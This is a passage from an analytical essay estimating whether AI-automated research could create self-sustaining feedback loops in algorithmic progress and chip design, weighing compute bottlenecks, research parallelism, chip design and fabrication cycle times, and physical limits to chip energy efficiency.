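| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 12× | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | Low estimate from Ho and Whitfill | 7.8× | 0.68 |
| 1.9 | High estimate from Ho and Whitfill | 3.7× | 1.07 |
| 2.1 | Efficiency grows 10× a year | 3.2× | 1.18 |

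With a return of 1.9, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8% per ECI point, and the same fourfold gain is just enough to meet it. By this calculation, the gain becomes enough at a return of about 1.8.

But this combination may not be valid, because the studies define research inputs differently. Chan and colleagues apply r to research labour, while Cunningham and colleagues include compute. One estimate of the cost of training models suggests that labour makes up a third of research spending. If that share measures labour's contribution, a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would raise total research effort by a factor of only 1.6. The loop strength would then be 0.19 with a return of 1 and 0.36 with a return of 1.9.

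If the 1.9 refers to labour alone, the fourfold gain is the right number to use. But that return would include all the progress that researchers' growing supply of compute made possible, so it might not hold if labour grew and compute did not.

The survey answer is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. With a twofold gain, the loop strength stays below 1 for every return in the table. A laboratory could measure the gain better by giving a newer model to randomly chosen teams and comparing how much research they and the other teams complete.

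The gain per point may, however, have recently risen above the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, above the 15% threshold even with a return of 1. Two company figures suggest that AI's contribution has grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's figure for research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in less than half a year, according to Chan and colleagues.

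On balance, the evidence suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, because the calculations that exceed the threshold all use the fourfold figure without reducing it for labour's share of research. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also conclude that the gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. But these studies are not independent, because Davidson co-wrote three of the works discussed here and Whitfill contributed to both the 1.9 estimate and the September calibration.

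### Experiments need compute

The strongest reason to doubt a feedback loop in software alone is that AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas on chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. Running more AI researchers does not add chips for experiments, and may use some of those chips.

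Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a month, and 10 of them lead to an improvement. With unlimited AI labour and the same chips, it could still run only 100. If the AI researchers chose experiments so well that all 100 succeeded, progress would be ten times as fast. Any further speedup would require experiments that use less computing power or produce larger improvements.

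In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative price of labour and experimental compute to try to estimate how easily laboratories can replace compute with labour. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. The constraint is much weaker if small experiments remain informative.

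Researchers may learn little from a small experiment about what works in a large model; for example, some improvements save more compute in larger runs. But researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and AI systems might get better at making these predictions and at choosing what to test. In April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. These were single decisions, so the result does not show how much compute better choices would save over a whole project.

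Better chips provide more compute for research experiments as well as for training. If experiments made up two thirds of research effort, chips with 10% more operations per dollar would raise effort by about 6.6% at the same spending. An AI tool that improved chips would therefore speed up software research too, though a gain of a few per cent in one block of a chip would have only a small effect.

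Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute to see how much each input adds. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in the experiment, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would be far cheaper but would share the weaknesses of the earlier surveys on hypothetical inputs.

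### More researchers at once

Research is also hard to divide among many workers. Chan and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, and that valuable projects may consist of steps that have to happen in order. This matters because a laboratory's AI workforce could be far larger than its human one. They estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people.

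Economists often represent this problem with an exponent λ, so that multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the rate of discovery by N^λ. With λ = 1, a workforce 1,000 times as large makes discoveries 1,000 times as fast. With λ = 0.5 it makes them about 32 times as fast, and with λ = 0.3 about 8 times as fast.

One reply is that historical estimates of r already include some of this waste, because researchers were duplicating work as laboratories grew. A low λ therefore need not put r below 1, but it still slows the acceleration. At the same r, halving λ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the time to a singularity, from 5.5 years to about 11 when r = 1.2. The historical growth in staff was also gradual, and a sudden jump from thousands of researchers to millions could waste much more effort than these estimates reflect.

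AI workers might coordinate better than people, since copies of one model can share results quickly, and faster thinking helps with steps that have to happen in order. But the little evidence available shows sharply diminishing returns. METR researchers measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT for a given amount of money. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors achieved further speed-ups for about $2,500 per 1%. The agents' results come from a single run on one small task, so newer agents or a broader problem could give a different result.

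Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce temporary spurts of progress if it improves some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute. Cutting the compute for one step to almost zero only halves the total, and all further gains have to come from the other step. Work on kernels is easy to test automatically, but its potential gains are similarly limited, so it may speed up early and then reach its limit.

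### Gains that need more compute

Suppose AI systems do discover much better algorithms. These may be of little use without more training compute if, as Gundlach's team found, most of the gains have come from improvements that work best in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with:

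capability = min(A, T) × T

The expression min(A, T) means the smaller of the two numbers, so algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability with A × T | Capability with min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

Doubling A from 5 to 10 doubles capability in both models. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100 in the usual model but has no effect in the other, because T is now the smaller number. From then on, the elasticity of capability to algorithms is zero, so the strength of the software loop is also zero, and more automated software research would not restart it.

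Compute has the opposite effect here. Doubling T from 10 to 20 quadruples capability, because it both enlarges the training run and lets the developer use more of the better algorithms. A 4% gain in compute from better chips would raise capability by about 8%. If this formula were roughly correct, the chip loops would matter much more than they appear to in models of software alone.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found these algorithms because laboratories kept scaling up. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look instead for methods that work in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. But apart from the transformer, the small-scale gains that Gundlach's team measured were modest, and nobody yet knows whether a determined search at fixed compute would find larger ones.

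## How long a better chip design takes to become more compute

A better chip design adds no compute until a factory has made the chips and a company has installed them. AI tools mostly speed up the design work. If design takes half of the time between the first plans and large-scale use, even instant design would only halve the total time. Companies can develop several generations of chips at once, so the delay matters less for steady progress than for a feedback loop in which each new chip must be running before it can help design the next.

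### The case for designing chips in weeks

Ricursive Intelligence, a startup founded by two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, makes the most ambitious case for faster design. In the company's launch announcement (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025), Goldie argued that a design process lasting several years was holding back the whole field.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini says that AI methods change faster than companies can design chips, so nobody can really develop a model and its chip together. Goldie adds that GPUs were originally meant for graphics, and that fitting chips and models to each other would yield more effective compute. OpenAI's Jalapeño lends this some support, since most of its lead in tokens per watt came from an architecture built for inference.

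Faster design could also make many more specialised chips worthwhile. According to Infobae, Goldie said at a conference in October 2026 that a company that needs a year or two to design each chip has to be very selective, but one that needs a week could make custom chips for space, virtual reality or biological computing.

Cost may limit this more than time does. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, which led the startup's first funding round, puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, of which 50–70% is labour. At $625 million, a chip that cuts the cost of running a company's models by 20% pays for itself only if the company would otherwise spend about $3.1 billion on running them. If labour is 60% of the design cost and AI removes 90% of it, the design costs about $290 million and the break-even spending falls to about $1.4 billion.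 More companies could then afford a custom chip, but not for a small product. A chip for hearing aids, which Goldie also mentions, would make sense only with a much cheaper manufacturing process.

Goldie also argues that efficient chips make better use of factories and data centres. She expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, or about 6.3-fold a year, and she does not want to build 10,000 times as many data centres. If energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, it would rise about 5.4-fold in five years, and data centres would still need roughly 1,900 times as much electricity. Her forecast may be far too high, but if it is right, chips would have to improve much faster than they do now to greatly reduce the amount of construction needed.

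### What Ricursive has shown

Ricursive raised $35 million at its launch and another $300 million two months later, at a valuation of $4 billion, according to SVDaily's *Ricursive Intelligence Scores $400 Million Series A* (2026). In January 2026, CIOL noted that the company had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks or products. Its profile on the website of DAC, a chip-design conference, lists AlphaChip and three prize-winning papers by members of its team. This work shows expertise, but it doesn't show that the company can design a whole chip in a week.

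Ricursive Intelligence released a language model, Ripple-65B Preview, in November 2026. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a score of 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, slightly above the 80.1 of a much larger American open model. The model cost $32 million to develop. The company uses a variant of it in its chip-design platform, but the announcement contains no chip-design results. It does report that changes to the training recipe cut the compute needed for a given performance on code by up to 16-fold in a smaller model. So the company's main published gain so far is in software, and it did not have to wait for chips to be manufactured to get it.

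It is also unclear how much of the design process the platform covers. According to the launch announcement, it would speed up every stage. But etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a narrower target, the steps from synthesis to sign-off, which begin after engineers have finished the specification, architecture, RTL and verification. If those earlier stages took 70% of the design time, making the rest ten times as fast would cut the total by only 27%. Designing a chip in a week would require AI to do most of the earlier work too.

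Training data could be another obstacle. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) argues that data and reusable circuit blocks are the main barriers to entry, because most real designs never leave the companies that made them. Goldie's answer is to generate synthetic designs, which could provide far more examples than customers would share. Synthetic data has worked well for code, but synthetic circuits may lack the awkward features of real products, and AlphaChip's results on unfamiliar designs were mixed. Ricursive could address most of these doubts by having one complete design manufactured and publishing its specification, the engineering hours it took and measurements of the finished chip.

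### From finished design to working chips

The table's design estimates come from Sequoia Capital. The fabrication range combines the two figures from Wong and colleagues, and the dates for Jalapeño come from OpenAI's conference presentation.

| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Design for an older manufacturing process | 12–24 months |
| Design for a 5- or 3-nanometre process | 18–36 months |
| Jalapeño, first RTL to tape-out | 9 months |
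| Tape-out to first chips, typical | 2–4 months |
| Jalapeño, tape-out to first chips | About 6 months |

Huxiu claims that AI is already cutting chip design time from the usual 18–24 months to less than a year. Its one example is the Jalapeño chip, so the claim needs evidence from more chips.

Jalapeño took six months to go from tape-out to first chips, which is longer than the typical range. Packaging, in which a factory mounts the compute die and its memory on a shared base and connects them, may account for the extra time. Testing, transport or waiting for a production slot could also have added to it.

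A chip design may need revision after the first chips are made. OpenAI was still revising Jalapeño nine months after its first tape-out. Each revision adds months of fabrication, however quickly AI finds the fix, so an AI system that catches a serious fault before tape-out could save more time than one that shortens layout work by a few weeks.

The company then has to order chips in volume and install them. Chan and colleagues write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Some of this work can happen in parallel, because builders can start on a data centre before the chip design is finished. Faster design may then gain nothing. If the building takes 36 months and its chips take 30 to design and manufacture, having the chips a year earlier only means storing them or finding space elsewhere. Similarly, if production has to wait for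 a new chip factory, finishing the design earlier is of little use.

### How much faster the whole cycle becomes

If design takes a fraction s of the cycle and becomes k times as fast, and the stages follow one another, the whole cycle speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.5 and k = 10, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. It stays below 2 however large k becomes, because the other half of the cycle takes as long as before.

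The next table assumes that design takes 21 months, the middle of the usual range given by OpenAI's head of hardware, and that the first chips arrive six months after tape-out. The second row adds an invented figure of 15 months for volume production and installation.

| End of the cycle | Share taken by design (s) | Design twice as fast | Design ten times as fast | Design in one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
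| First chips, after 27 months | 0.78 | 1.6× | 3.3× | 4.3× |
| Large-scale use, after 42 months | 0.50 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× |

Faster design looks much more valuable when time is measured only to the first chips rather than to large-scale use. For large-scale use, most of the benefit comes from cutting design from 21 months to about two. Going from two months to one week saves less than two more months out of 23, so a similar time saving in packaging or installation would help as much.

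A faster cycle also may not make chips improve proportionally faster, because part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing processes, which arrive on a separate schedule. A company that releases chips twice as often on the same process may get a smaller improvement each time.

### Overlapping generations and software

The formula describes one chip, but companies can start the next chip before finishing the last. With a 42-month cycle, a company can release a chip every 14 months by working on three at once. If design took two months instead of 21, the same engineers could complete many more designs. The number of new chips per year could then rise by much more than a factor of 1.8, until mask costs, factory capacity or the work of writing software for each chip became the limit.

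The speed of the feedback loop, however, depends on how long a chip takes to contribute to its successors. It can't contribute until it is in service, which takes 42 months in this example, or 23 if design is ten times as fast. Having three projects in progress does not shorten that wait, so engineers would design a chip started 14 months after the first with the help of AI running on older hardware.

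Software improvements largely avoid the delay because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would grow about eightfold in those 23 months, while operations per dollar, growing 40% a year, would not quite double. Developers can also fit a model to chips that already exist. Ricursive chose the architecture of Ripple-65B to suit Nvidia's hardware, and reports that training used 40% of the chips' theoretical speed without custom kernels. So part of the joint design its founders want is possible now, although it leaves the chip itself unchanged.

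### Replacing the installed chips

When a new chip first reaches data centres, most of the world's AI compute still comes from older chips. How quickly that changes depends mainly on how fast total capacity grows. The table assumes companies keep their old chips running. Its first growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate for capacity since 2022, the second is Epoch's more recent figure for growth in quarterly additions, and the third is a hypothetical slowdown.

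| Growth in total capacity per year | Share from chips installed in the past year | Time until older chips supply under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 70% | 1.9 years |
| 2.5× | 60% | 2.5 years |
| 1.2× | 17% | 12.6 years |

At current growth rates, newer chips outnumber older ones long before the older ones wear out. If every chip installed in a year were 10% better thanks to AI, total compute at the end of that year would be about 6–7% higher. In the slowdown, it would be 1.7% higher. Real gains would come more slowly, because companies keep buying older designs for some time after new ones appear.

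If a data centre has no spare electricity, its owner may remove working chips early to make room for more efficient ones. This speeds up replacement, but it also means some of the new chips replace existing compute instead of adding to it.

### Which shortages a better design can ease

An AI accelerator needs a compute die, memory, packaging and electricity, and the scarcest of these determines how many accelerators can run. In this invented example, memory is the limit:

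| Input | Accelerators it allows | What a better design could do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100,000 | Store numbers in fewer bits |
| Electricity | 105,000 | Use less energy for arithmetic and moving data |
| Advanced packaging | 110,000 | Use fewer or smaller dies per package |
| Factory capacity for compute dies | 120,000 | Make each die smaller |

If AI shrinks the compute die by 10%, the factory can make about 133,000 dies, but there is still only enough memory for 100,000 accelerators. If a new design instead needs 20% less memory per accelerator, there is enough memory for 125,000 but only enough electricity for 105,000, so the gain is 5%.

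A design that does 50% more work with the same die, memory, package and power would raise total compute by 50%, whichever of those inputs was scarce. This supports the founders' emphasis on architecture rather than small savings in area. But such gains are harder to achieve than small area savings, especially when memory speed limits performance.

At least some companies seem to have struggled to secure memory and factory capacity in 2026. Newcomer's *Benchmark Backs Early-Stage Startup Tendrils Compute as Chip Momentum Builds*, citing The Information, reports that the chip startup MatX and the investment firm Coatue discussed a multibillion-dollar joint venture to help MatX pay for memory and reserve capacity with manufacturers. This is second-hand news about one startup, so it doesn't show which input was scarcest for the industry, or how much packaging and electricity held back larger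 companies.

Newcomer lists several chip startups that raised large sums in 2026, including Etched, which investors valued at $21 billion. If AI let many more companies finish a design, they would compete for the same memory and factories, which is a problem for the idea of custom chips for everyone. The new chips would add compute only to the extent that they used those inputs better than the chips they displaced.

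### How much more efficient chips could become

In a digital chip, most signals travel by charging or discharging a small capacitance, which stores electric charge. Switching a signal uses about CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Halving the capacitance halves the energy, and halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), voltage has effectively stopped falling, but each new manufacturing process still reduces capacitance.

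*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. It adds up the energy lost to switching transistors, charging the wires between them and current leaking through transistors that are off. The resulting limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the possible improvement could be anywhere from 20-fold to 2,000-fold.

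*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate of the practical minimum for CMOS, about 100 femtojoules per operation. A femtojoule is 10^−15 joules. The next table puts the estimates on one scale. The H100's figure is its power divided by its peak speed.

| Case | Energy per operation (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 at peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 710 |
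| Pessimistic minimum for CMOS | 100 |
| Proposed devices beyond digital CMOS | 1–100 |
| Estimated CMOS limit, 4-bit numbers | 0.2 |

On the pessimistic estimate, chips could become only about seven times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that would take about six years from the H100's release in 2022. The 200-fold improvement in the other estimate would take about 16 years from 2023. Number formats explain some of the difference, because multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones. But adjusting for this would raise the lower of the two energy limits only to about 3 femtojoules, so the two papers must also differ in what they count or in how much they expect transistors and wires to improve.

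Both figures are far from the most basic physical limit, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most 3.48 × 10^20 erasures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) explains that this number isn't directly comparable with operations per joule, because each arithmetic operation involves many bits. Even so, a 4-bit operation at the estimated CMOS limit would use about 74,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, which leaves a lot of room for other kinds of device to be more efficient.

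*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that data movement, rather than arithmetic, can dominate energy use in many modern workloads. It recommends larger on-chip memories and arrangements that keep data near the circuits that use them. Engineers can make these changes without a new manufacturing process, so AI-assisted design has the most room to help here.

Estimates of current efficiency vary so much that it is hard to say how much room for improvement remains. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives recent Nvidia systems an effective 10^12 to 10^13 operations per joule, or 100–1,000 femtojoules per operation, with memory and connections included. *Predictive first-principles simulations* implies about 10,000 femtojoules per operation for a whole system today. Measuring the energy complete systems use on the same models would narrow this range and help avoid judging progress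 by chip speed alone. Nvidia's Rubin chips, for example, are faster than the previous Blackwell generation but draw about twice as much power, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* does not count them as strictly more efficient.

These limits also apply to Goldie's forecast. Even if chips became 200 times as efficient within five years, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would still take 50 times as much electricity.

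### Could AI speed up manufacturing research?

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* argues that further progress will need new devices and materials, not better architecture alone. One proposal is to multiply and add with analogue circuits, which need far fewer transistors than digital ones. AI tools that improve layouts or RTL don't provide these technologies, which require manufacturing research, much of it physical.

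Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, allow for this when they estimate the return to chip research. They start from a return of about 5 for all research inputs. If thinking and planning make up 60% of those inputs and the rest is physical, the return to AI labour alone is about 3. They roughly double this because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They lower the estimate further because some experts believe current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect the return to stay comfortably above the threshold of 1.

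The calculation assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of laboratory work. If it can't, the cycle-time formula estimates the gain better. If 60% of the work became ten times as fast and the other 40% stayed the same, research would speed up by a factor of about 2.2, and by at most 2.5 even if AI did its 60% instantly. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of inputs as a share of time.

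Physical work could be a major constraint because wafers take so long to process. If each round of experiments takes ten weeks in the factory, researchers can complete about five rounds a year, however quickly an AI system analyses the results. Twenty rounds would take nearly four years. AI could help by choosing better experiments, running more of them in parallel, or using simulations to rule out poor materials before anyone makes a test wafer. If that halved the number of rounds, the work would take about two years.

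Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have reported gains in design and software, which are weak evidence of how well AI would do at this kind of research. A chip manufacturer could test this by giving AI systems to some of the teams working on comparable process steps, then counting how many rounds of wafers each team needs to reach the same yield.
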